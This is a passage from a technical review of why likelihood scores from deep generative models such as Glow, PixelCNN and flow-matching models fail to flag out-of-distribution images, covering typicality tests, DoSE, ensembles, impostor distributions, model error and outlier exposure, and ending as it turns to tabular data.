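The bias also appears with a single observation, as when an OOD detector applies a frozen model to one input. The 5 per cent test then rejects any decay time above 3.0. Times drawn from the triangular distribution never exceed 2, so they all pass.

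### The typical set

Machine-learning researchers reached a two-sided test by a different route, through the typical set. For a batch of M inputs and a density p with entropy H(p), the batch is typical if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H(p) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For one input from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the left-hand side simplifies to ½ | ‖x‖² − d |. An input is therefore typical if its squared length is close to d, which places it in a thin shell, or annulus, of radius √d around the centre.

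In 3,072 dimensions the radius is 55.4, and nearly all samples have a length between 53 and 58. The density at half that radius is e¹¹⁵² times higher, but a shell of the same thickness there has e²¹²⁹ times less volume, so samples almost never fall in it. The density is highest at the centre, but a sample is even less likely to land near it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that image models behave in a similar way. Their earlier FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any image they tried, yet it never generated one. Their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything resembling a house number. They therefore proposed checking whether inputs lie in the typical set, using these steps:

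1. Average −log p over the training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M held-out images and record how far the average −log p of each batch lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

For a single image, M = 1 and the procedure is a two-sided threshold on the likelihood. It flags an image whose likelihood is much higher or much lower than those of the training images.

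The first step differs from the definition, which uses the model's own entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating that entropy from images the model generated, but detection usually got worse. With a Glow model trained on ImageNet, the share of SVHN pairs flagged fell from 78 to 29 per cent. The version that worked better therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to those of the training data rather than those of the model's own output. For a network, the two can be quite different, as with the flow that gave its own digits much lower likelihoods than real digits.

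The next table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 5 per cent in every case. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

| Model | Trained on | Foreign batches | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
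| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger batches help if the foreign images have a different average score from the training images. The average of −log p over a large batch from a source Q approaches H(Q) + KL(Q‖p). If this sum equals the average for the training data, no batch is large enough to tell the two apart, because the foreign data's misfit (the KL term) exactly offsets their lower entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that sufficiently large batches reveal any alternative whose typical set does not lie inside the model's.

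In a Glow model trained on CelebA faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value. Even when the test used whole data sets as batches, the CIFAR-10 average was closer to the training average than the held-out faces' average was. A threshold that flagged the CIFAR-10 images would therefore have flagged the held-out faces too.

The PixelCNN result in the last row of the table shows that a model can contain evidence of foreign images that its likelihood value does not reflect. Two other tests, which used the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels, flagged 99 and 100 per cent of the letter batches at M = 25. But they flagged only 70 and 59 per cent of the handwritten-digit batches, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

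### Wrong inputs at the right distance

Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the input is a vector in which every coordinate equals 1. Its squared length is 3,072, so its log-likelihood equals the expected log-likelihood, and it gets the best possible score on the typicality test. Yet a sample from the model would almost never look like this, since the chance that all 3,072 coordinates are even positive is one in 2³⁰⁷². Any other pattern of ones and minus ones also passes, as does a vector with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere.

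A likelihood test has the same weakness in Heinrich's example of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The test checks only the variance, so data generated by flipping a coin to choose between two values, one standard deviation above the mean and one below it, would almost always pass. Heinrich concludes that the only possible results of such a test for whether data are Gaussian are "No" and "Maybe".

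In high dimensions, an entire source of foreign data can also have the same average log-likelihood as the training data. If the foreign data in the earlier example, which have half the model's standard deviation, are shifted from a mean of 0 to 0.866 in every coordinate, the average squared value of a coordinate becomes 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as under the model. The foreign data still have 2,129 nats less entropy than the training data, but their KL divergence from the model rises to 2,129 nats, so the average log-likelihoods are equal.

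The squared length of the foreign inputs also varies less, with a standard deviation of 52 against 78 for the model's own samples. A typicality test that flags 5 per cent of normal inputs flags only 0.3 per cent of the foreign ones, and its AUROC is about 0.37, which is worse than chance. Yet averaging the coordinates of each input would identify all the foreign inputs, because the average is about 0.87 for a foreign input and almost always within 0.06 of zero for a normal one.

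Image detectors can fail in the same way. Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10. Using the typicality test instead of the raw likelihood raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790, but lowered it against CelebA faces from 0.496 to 0.421. The faces' likelihoods overlap those of the CIFAR-10 images and are more concentrated, as the triangular data's were. The likelihood of a random CIFAR-10 photograph therefore tends to be further from the average than that of a random face, so the test rates the photograph as less typical. In the SVHN comparison, the images rated least typical were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which have exceptionally high likelihoods.

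The same study applied 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 test images. The typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. It raised the AUROC for altered contrast from 0.19 to 0.69 but stayed slightly below chance for JPEG compression (0.44) and artificial fog (0.48).

Like the likelihood, the typicality test depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh note that the test passes every input once a transformation has made the density uniform.

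### Using more than one number

Morningstar and colleagues blame the choice of statistic for part of the failure. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent-noise term and a volume term. Two images can differ greatly in both terms and still have the same log-likelihood, so a test on the sum can't distinguish them.

Their method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), is named after the density of states in physics, which is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of a property such as energy. For a flow, DoSE computes three statistics for every training image: the log-likelihood and its two terms. It then fits a smooth density curve to each statistic. It scores a new image by summing the log-densities of its three values under these curves, and classifies the image as out-of-distribution if the score is low. For VAEs, it uses five statistics, including the reconstruction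 term and the KL term of the likelihood bound.

This helped with the CelebA model, where the typicality test is weak. CIFAR-10 images had about the same total log-likelihood as faces but divided it differently between the two terms. The AUROC was 0.404 for the likelihood, 0.634 for typicality and 0.861 for DoSE. A variant that used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training images' statistics taken together, reached 0.949. Nalisnick and colleagues had considered the overlap in likelihoods a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods from deep generative models. Morningstar and colleagues' result suggests that in this case much of the limitation came from adding the two terms.

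Later results are less encouraging. The table compares AUROCs from the 2020 study, which used Glow, with those from 2026, which used flow matching.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | Study | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
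| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Morningstar and colleagues | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 |

The two studies disagree most about CelebA. Their results differ even for the raw likelihood, so the difference can't come only from how DoSE or the typicality test works. How the images were prepared may explain some of it. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA images to the size of the CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images instead would blur them and make detection trivial. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair dropped from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging to shrinking.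 The two studies also used different models, and the results don't separate these two possible causes.

Adding statistics makes it harder for out-of-distribution data to pass, because the data must look normal on all of them. Including some useless statistics does little harm. When Morningstar and colleagues added 10,000 statistics that were random noise to a detector that separates images of clothing from digits, the AUROC fell by only about 1 per cent. Adding about 100 statistics on which the out-of-distribution images looked normal was enough to weaken the detector noticeably. Even so, for a flow, DoSE reduces 3,072 colour values to two independent numbers, since its third statistic is the sum of the other two. Any source that matches the training data on those numbers will pass.

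### Ensembles

A typicality test can also fail because the model has learned the wrong distribution. Laine and Tomlin (2020) studied this in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, using artificial data with a known density: a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They trained five models of the same form from different random starting points. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some of those had to stretch across the empty space between clusters.

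Nearly all the real data were typical under every model, so the false-alarm rate was low. But only about 40 per cent of the samples from each learned model were typical under the true density. The rest were out-of-distribution, yet the model's own typicality test would have accepted most of them. Laine and Tomlin therefore propose accepting an input only if it is typical under every model in an ensemble. Different models make different mistakes, so the set of inputs typical under all of them can be much closer to the true typical set. Laine and Tomlin prove that a suitable ensemble exists under certain conditions.

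They also bound the probability that the typicality test misses a batch of n foreign inputs when the model is exact. Apart from terms in the tolerance ε, the bound is

exp(−n [KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)])

The bound becomes small only when the foreign data have a lower average log-likelihood than the normal data. For the impostor with a mean of 0.866, the bracket is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee for any n.

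An ensemble does not solve this problem either, because it can correct the separate errors of its models but not a weakness in the statistic they all use. If every model has learned the Gaussian perfectly, they all have the same typical set, and the vector of ones lies in it.

Choi and colleagues score an input by taking the average log-likelihood across an ensemble of models and subtracting its variance. They hoped that the models would disagree more about foreign inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's success on SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.332 on SVHN with five models, and found that the variance was about the same for normal and foreign images.

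### Every single score has impostors

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem affects any score that can give different inputs the same value, whether or not it uses a likelihood. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and φ(x) the test statistic, which may use exact knowledge of P. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any such φ, there are distributions Q, different from P, for which the test's power equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC against Q is 0.5.

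The proof constructs Q directly. Group the inputs by their value of φ and leave the total probability of each group unchanged. Within some groups, choose a subset A of the inputs and reduce its share of the probability. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the new distribution within such a group is proportional to

λ p(x | φ) for x in A, and p(x | φ) for all other x

P and Q are different distributions, but φ(x) has the same distribution under both. A test that uses only φ(x) therefore rejects inputs from Q exactly as often as inputs from P.

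Their example uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions with the log-density as the score. The log-density depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so moving points without changing that distance doesn't change their scores. The example applies two such transformations to the Gaussian. The first flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which puts every point in the upper right or lower left quarter of the plane. The second moves each point onto the diagonal, to (z, z) with z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The original and the two transformed distributions look different when plotted, but their histograms of log-density are identical. The typicality score is a function of the log-density, so it can't distinguish them either.

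A tester who knew which impostor to expect could do better. Points drawn from the Gaussian almost never lie exactly on the diagonal, so a test that flags points there would detect the second impostor every time with no false alarms. The first impostor is harder to detect because half of the Gaussian's points lie in the same two quarters, so the best possible test on one point would have an AUROC of 0.75.

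Not every impostor matters in practice. For any test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, discarding the normal inputs that the test rejects leaves an impostor that always passes. It consists entirely of ordinary inputs, so no operator would want to detect it. The theorem matters in practice because impostors can also be as strange as the vector of ones. The theorem alone doesn't show whether photographs of faces or house numbers are impostors.

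### Why prefer the typical set?

Zhang and colleagues also question the reason for using the typical set. It is only one of many sets that are small compared with the whole space yet contain nearly all the probability. Its supporters cite these two properties as the reason an input outside it is suspicious.

Suppose each position in a sequence of ones and zeros independently has a 75 per cent chance of being a one. The most probable sequence is all ones, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences have about 75 per cent ones. If we take the set of typical sequences and replace the one that has all its ones before its zeros with the all-ones sequence, the set stays the same size and its total probability rises. With 100 positions, the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵ times as probable as the sequence it replaces, or nearly 850 billion times. By the usual argument, the new set is at least as good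 a definition of normal, but it includes the all-ones sequence and excludes the sorted one.

The typical set is distinctive because its members have nearly equal probability, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should need that. The choice between the two sets makes more sense when we consider which faults each would detect. Rejecting the all-ones sequence detects a machine that prints only ones, and rejecting the sorted sequence detects a machine that prints its output in order. Someone who considers the first fault more likely has a good reason to use the typical set, but that reason comes from their knowledge of faults rather than from the distribution P.

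### What the theorem rules out

By Proposition 1, no test on one input has power against every alternative, but a test may still have high power against a stated class of alternatives, such as handwritten digits or images damaged by a faulty camera. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify the foreign distributions they care about before comparing detectors. A likelihood ratio, for example, is optimal if its denominator describes the foreign inputs correctly, but it loses power against other alternatives.

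The theorem concerns decisions about single inputs. Given enough independent observations of one quantity, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will detect any fixed difference from a fully specified continuous distribution. A screening system that judges each image separately can't accumulate evidence this way. The batch version of the typicality test can, but it still misses sources with the same average score.

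Greater model capacity does not remove test bias. A larger network can only bring the estimated density closer to P, and the bias remains even when P is known. The triangular example uses a fully specified density, the vector of ones passes under a perfect Gaussian model, and Zhang and colleagues allow the test statistic to use P itself. Passing a neural detector's test is therefore also only a "Maybe". Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems should treat an input as foreign until the evidence shows otherwise. This would need auxiliary data sets to represent foreign inputs, so the tester would again have to specify what kinds of input to guard against.

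## Model error outside the training data

A likelihood test can accept out-of-distribution inputs even when it uses the exact density of the training distribution. The high likelihoods that real models of CIFAR-10 give to SVHN's house numbers may have a different cause. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 might give these images a density of zero, and the high likelihoods would then be model errors.

In the classical examples, the model is too rigid and the error lies where the data are, so a histogram or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows the mismatch. A large flow can closely match its training images and held-out images of the same kind, yet assign badly wrong densities to kinds of image that were not in its training data. Held-out images can't reveal this error, because none fall in the region where the model is wrong.

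### How little a foreign region costs

Suppose p₀ is an excellent model of CIFAR-10 and r is an excellent model of house numbers. Now move 1 per cent of the probability to the house numbers:

p(x) = 0.99 p₀(x) + 0.01 r(x)

A photograph's log-likelihood under p is at most about 0.01 nats lower than under p₀, because ln 0.99 is about −0.01. As with slightly contaminated training data, the foreign images also lose little log-likelihood. A house number's log-likelihood under p is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, lower than under r. Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, used the same bound to show that likelihood is a poor indicator of sample quality. If a model produces noise 99 per cent of the time and otherwise follows a good model, its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats per image lower than the good model's.

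Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 that averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on photographs, and another on SVHN that averaged 2.057 on house numbers. A mixture with 99% weight on the CIFAR-10 model and 1% on the SVHN model would average at most 2.059 on house numbers. Its average on photographs would be less than 0.00001 higher than the CIFAR-10 model's, a difference too small to notice. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues trained the same autoregressive model five times on clothing images, changing only the random seed, the average log-likelihood varied with a standard deviation of 6 nats per image.

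The weight could also be far smaller than 1 per cent. The actual CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers, about 1,020 bits per image more than the SVHN model. A mixture of the SVHN model, with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰⁷), and a model that gives house numbers no density would reproduce this average. The mixture would generate a house number about once in 10³⁰⁷ samples, which would explain why Nalisnick and colleagues never saw their model generate one.

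In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the distribution P of normal inputs is uniform over a million inputs, and there are 10,000 foreign inputs that P never produces. A model moves 1 per cent of the probability from the normal inputs to the foreign ones and divides it equally among them. Each normal input then has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each foreign input has 10⁻⁶, so every foreign input ranks above every normal one. The average log-likelihood of normal inputs falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 foreign inputs, moving 0.01 per cent is enough to produce the same ranking, and the average falls to −13.8156.

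In general, the share of probability that has to move must exceed

|Q| / (|P| + |Q|)

where |P| and |Q| are the numbers of normal and foreign inputs. This also accounts for the asymmetry between datasets. If the 10,000 inputs are the normal ones and the million are foreign, the model would have to misplace 99 per cent of its probability before the foreign inputs ranked higher. Any validation set would expose that.

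It is hard to establish whether the counts for real images differ in this way, but Zhang and colleagues think they probably do, because far more combinations of pixels give a textured pattern than a smooth one. At the smooth extreme, only about 17 million images are a single colour, out of roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of 32 × 32 pixels in 8-bit colour.

### Why training leaves the choice open

Maximum likelihood compares models only by their densities at the training images, which leaves their densities at other images largely unconstrained. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that for any bounded density p, any finite training set and any finite set of out-of-distribution images, there is another density that equals p at every training image and is arbitrarily high at every out-of-distribution image.

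One can construct it by drawing a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together contain at most half the probability, and leaving p unchanged inside them. All the remaining probability then goes into tiny balls around the foreign images. The training likelihood stays the same, but the new density is zero at almost every held-out image, so it would fail validation. The mixture is a more realistic worry because it also passes validation.

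Training also penalises a model much more for leaving out possible training images than for including foreign ones. It minimises KL(P‖p_θ), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where training images can occur. Placing a small fraction of the probability on foreign images raises the divergence by only about that fraction. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with limited data, maximum likelihood therefore favours distributions that are too spread out.

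According to Kirichenko and colleagues, where the spare probability goes depends on inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a model's architecture and training procedure. These assumptions lead training to one of the many solutions that fit the data about equally well.

### What flows learn from photographs

Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, consist mainly of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x_a, unchanged and transforms the other part, x_b:

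y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_a alone. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term, so a large s raises this part of the likelihood. But it also magnifies x_b + t, which moves the latent noise away from the centre, where its density is highest. A large s therefore increases the likelihood overall only if −t is close to x_b, meaning that the network has predicted the hidden pixels accurately. If its errors become ten times smaller, the best s rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats for each hidden value.

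In many of these layers, the hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so a hidden pixel has visible neighbours on every side. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small RealNVP trained on clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. The scale s was especially large on plain backgrounds, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. This gives a mechanism for the link between simplicity and likelihood that Serrà and colleagues had measured.

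The problem remains when the neighbours are removed. In another experiment, each layer had to predict the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted badly, but the later layers reproduced the hidden half almost perfectly, even for digits. The network was trained only on clothing, so it could not have learned what the top of a digit looks like. Instead, the first layer encodes information about one half of the image in the other half, and the next layer uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

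The flow may still learn what its training images show. For a RealNVP trained on faces, the researchers replaced the latent noise for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of an image. When they ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the square, even if the surrounding picture was a house number. Yet the same kind of model, trained on faces, had an AUROC of only 0.063 against SVHN, so what it had learned about faces had little effect on the score.

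Two changes to the architecture supported the diagnosis. The first passed the network's information through a narrow bottleneck, so that the network could not simply copy its input. In models trained on clothing, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same, so that clothing correctly scored higher than digits. The second change used a sequence of masks that makes information pass through several layers before it can help predict the part of the image it came from. This also gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. In models trained on faces, both changes helped, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

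Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because autoregressive models, VAEs and even a multivariate Gaussian fail too. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10, so their model contained only the average image and the correlations between pixels. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, worse than the 0.16 of their autoregressive network. Correlations between pixels are therefore enough to produce the failure, even without a neural network.

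Fine detail also strongly affects the scores of neural models. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) describes a test in which each 8-bit colour value randomly goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same. People can hardly see the difference, but the likelihood drops sharply. The paper concludes that the models give too much weight to details that matter little to an image's content. Some of the drop may not be model error, because random changes add entropy, which lowers the average log-likelihood even under a perfect model of the noisy images.

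Diffusion models can also remove noise from images unlike their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. When they added noise to close-up pictures of textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. The training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, failed badly at identifying the textures as out-of-distribution but worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

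### Training against foreign images

Changing the training can help only if a flow can represent a density that is high on photographs and low on house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another, until each image from the second set fell below a fixed threshold. The flow clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and clothing from digits.

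But the training did not generalise to other datasets. A flow trained to give faces a low likelihood still gave house numbers about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs, and a flow trained against house numbers still gave faces a similarly high likelihood. Each flow had learned to recognise the one dataset it was trained against, which is much easier than learning to distinguish the photographs from all other images.

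A broader set of foreign examples may work better. Outlier exposure is a method that trains a detector on a varied collection of outliers, in the hope that it will also recognise other kinds. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), which applies it to a RealNVP flow for mobile robots, adds this penalty to the usual loss for each pair of a normal image x_n and an outlier x_a:

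max(0, γ + L(x_n) − L(x_a))

Here L is the negative log-likelihood and γ is a margin. The penalty is zero when the outlier's log-likelihood is at least γ lower than the normal image's.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to PixelCNN++, using a large collection of small images from the web as outliers. Zhang and colleagues later trained the same kind of model on clothing while directly lowering the likelihood of digits.

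| Trained on | Outliers used in training | Tested against | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Varied small images | SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied small images | Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | MNIST | 0.097 | 1.000 | Zhang and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 results are more relevant to a detector that must handle unknown inputs, because SVHN was not the outlier set. The AUROC of 0.758 is still modest, and catching 95 per cent of the SVHN images would mean falsely flagging 86.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images.

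The model had trained on digits as outliers, so its perfect score on them is weaker evidence that it can detect outliers in general, but it shows that the architecture can separate digits from clothing. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing was −1,562 nats, compared with −1,550 after ordinary training, a difference of about 0.02 bits per pixel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing architectures can model normal images about as well without the fault, but that ordinary training does not produce such models.

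In theory, taking probability away from digits should raise the likelihood of clothing, if only slightly, but that likelihood fell by 12 nats, about twice the variation between random seeds. The solution that detects digits was therefore slightly worse by the maximum-likelihood criterion. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training or a larger network would eliminate this drop.

### Is the true density really low?

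These experiments show that model error can cause the failure. Whether it does so for CIFAR-10 and SVHN depends on the true density of CIFAR-10 at images of house numbers, which researchers disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues hold that the CIFAR-10 distribution and the distribution of house-number images have disjoint supports, so they would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If they are right, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house number, a perfect model would detect all of them, and the observed scores are due entirely to estimation error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this premise.

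The argument for disjoint supports is that if the supports overlapped, no test could separate the two datasets perfectly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the error rate could still be too small to matter. The Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions overlap everywhere, yet the length of an input almost always identifies which one it came from. So people's ability to tell house numbers from photographs doesn't show that the supports are disjoint.

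Their other objection is that when the supports of the normal and foreign distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than a perfect one. The best score for detecting a known foreign distribution q is the ratio p/q, where p is the distribution of the normal data. A model whose density is proportional to this ratio would therefore detect foreign inputs better than p itself, although it misrepresents the normal data. This is odd but not contradictory, and real models sometimes behave this way.

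Le Lan and Dinh reject the premise that the two distributions have disjoint supports. Adding even a little Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere in pixel space. They also argue that intuitions about density are unreliable in high dimensions, as the typical set shows, so we should not assume that the two distributions are completely separate.

The noise argument succeeds against a density of exactly zero, but it doesn't make the density high. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, with colours scaled from 0 to 1, and every photograph that CIFAR-10 could contain differs from a given house number by at least 0.05 per colour value (root mean square). The density at the house number is then lower than the peak around a single photograph by a factor of at least

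exp(3,072 × 0.05² / (2 × 0.01²)) = e³⁸⁴⁰⁰

For comparison, the Glow model's negative log-likelihood for an average CIFAR-10 photograph was about 7,400 nats. Noise of this size could not raise the house number's likelihood above that of the photographs. The uniform noise that people add when training flows would not even make the supports overlap, because it stays within the cube that belongs to each 8-bit image.

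Le Lan and Dinh's main argument still holds, because it relies on the choice of coordinates and requires only that the density be positive. But it explains the failure in ordinary pixel values only if the true density is higher at images of house numbers than at typical photographs, as the typical-set account proposes.

Wang and colleagues built a case in which this is true and they could check it. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, because they could compute a lower bound on its log-density. They then used 80,000 samples from the VAE to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which is a network that outputs a log-density up to an unknown constant. To create outliers, they set half of the VAE's code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of the prior and tends to raise the density. Both models correctly gave the outliers higher likelihoods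 on average, but the energy-based model separated them from normal images much less than the true density did.

Energy-based models had seemed to avoid the paradox by giving lower likelihoods to images from other datasets, such as house numbers. Wang and colleagues show that a model may do this because of its own inductive bias, even when the true density is high. However, they chose outliers that were likely to have a high true density, so we can't infer the true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number from their result.

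In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated how densities vary across ordinary photographs. They trained a network to output an image's log-density directly. One part of the training teaches the network to remove noise, as in a diffusion model, and another keeps its log-densities consistent between noise levels. They then used the network to compute the log-densities of 50,000 ImageNet test images, converted to greyscale and reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

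The highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. Images with small objects on blank backgrounds scored highest, and images full of dense texture scored lowest. Low-density images still appear in the test set because there are so many more of them, which offsets the low density of each. The scores had a long tail of high values, and the model's scores followed the same general pattern on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

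These results support part of the typical-set account, since high density and rarity clearly occur together. They fit less well with the idea that normal images all have nearly the same log-density. An ordinary photograph of a small object on a white background has a very high density, so a detector that rejects high densities would flag it.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), a follow-up on colour images, found a second peak of high densities that came from the greyscale photographs in ImageNet. These photographs are a genuine part of the training distribution, but they have a much higher density than the rest because their three colour channels are equal, which confines them to a thin slice of the space of colour images. The height of the peak needs some caution because it corresponds to a density of about 6,300 per colour value. A density that is even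 across an 8-bit image's cube can't exceed 256 per colour value, so the model must be placing narrow spikes inside the cubes.

All these densities are also estimates. Guth and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data and found that, with 100,000 images each, they gave nearly the same log-density to every image from both halves. The estimates therefore depend little on which photographs the model was trained on. But the two models had the same architecture and could share a bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also used only ImageNet images, so it can't show that either model is accurate on images from outside that dataset.

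The true density at an image of a house number is unknown. The mixture calculation shows that a nearly perfect model could score these images highly by mistake, so their high scores are not evidence that the true density is either high or low. This matters for choosing a remedy, because better estimation would help only if the fault is estimation error. Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests can help in the meantime, but regard them as a correction for a known error in the models. If a model wrongly gives very high scores to images unlike its training data, rejecting unusually high scores will catch some of them.

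### When a better density model detects worse

If estimation error causes the failure, one might expect detection to improve steadily as density models improve. Several experiments contradict this.

Zhang and colleagues took a Glow model that others had trained on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so its samples served as the "normal" images. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these samples and stopped training early on purpose. The smaller model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, against 3.45 for the true density. Yet it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the likelihood of faces more than that of normal images.

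Li and colleagues explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Normal data come from N(0, 1) and foreign data from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), and its likelihood is the score. The best density model has μ = 0 and an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −2 lowers the average log-likelihood by 2 nats but raises the AUROC to 0.921, which is close to the best possible. The AUROC rises because the score now decreases with x over nearly all the data. Moving μ further left makes the density model arbitrarily bad and the detector very slightly better.

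The improvement depends on knowing which side the foreign data are on. If they come from N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −2 peaks at their mean and its AUROC drops to 0.145, while the correct model still gets 0.855. So the example gives no reason to prefer bad density models in general. A wrong model does better when its errors happen to lower the likelihood of the foreign data relative to the in-distribution data, and an operator who doesn't know where the foreign data lie can't choose a model with such errors.

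The same conflict appears in realistic models. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class of ImageNet images, using features from a ResNet-50 classifier and one covariance matrix for all classes. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats the features as uncorrelated and equally spread. The likelihood of images from the known classes fell, but the detection of images from new classes improved at every step.

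A more accurate density can also contain distinctions that are irrelevant to detection. In another example from Li and colleagues, the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, and so are the breeds within each, a model that represents the breeds accurately gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector based on that probability would rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat. A cruder model that distinguished only dogs from cats would be better for detecting other animals.

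The limited evidence on model scale supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them against CIFAR-10. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor detectors, so improving the density helped up to a point. Beyond that point, the AUROC fell as the likelihood on faces kept rising. The flow-matching model tested in 2026 did hardly better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN than Glow had in 2018.

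## Where likelihood scores work: tables, learned features and text

Nearly all the failures so far involve image pixels. Likelihood scores often work well on tables of measurements, features from a trained network and some kinds of text. These successes help show which of the score's defects matter in practice.

### Tables of measurements

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection problems. For each table, they trained the flow on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared it with six classical detectors and seven neural ones.

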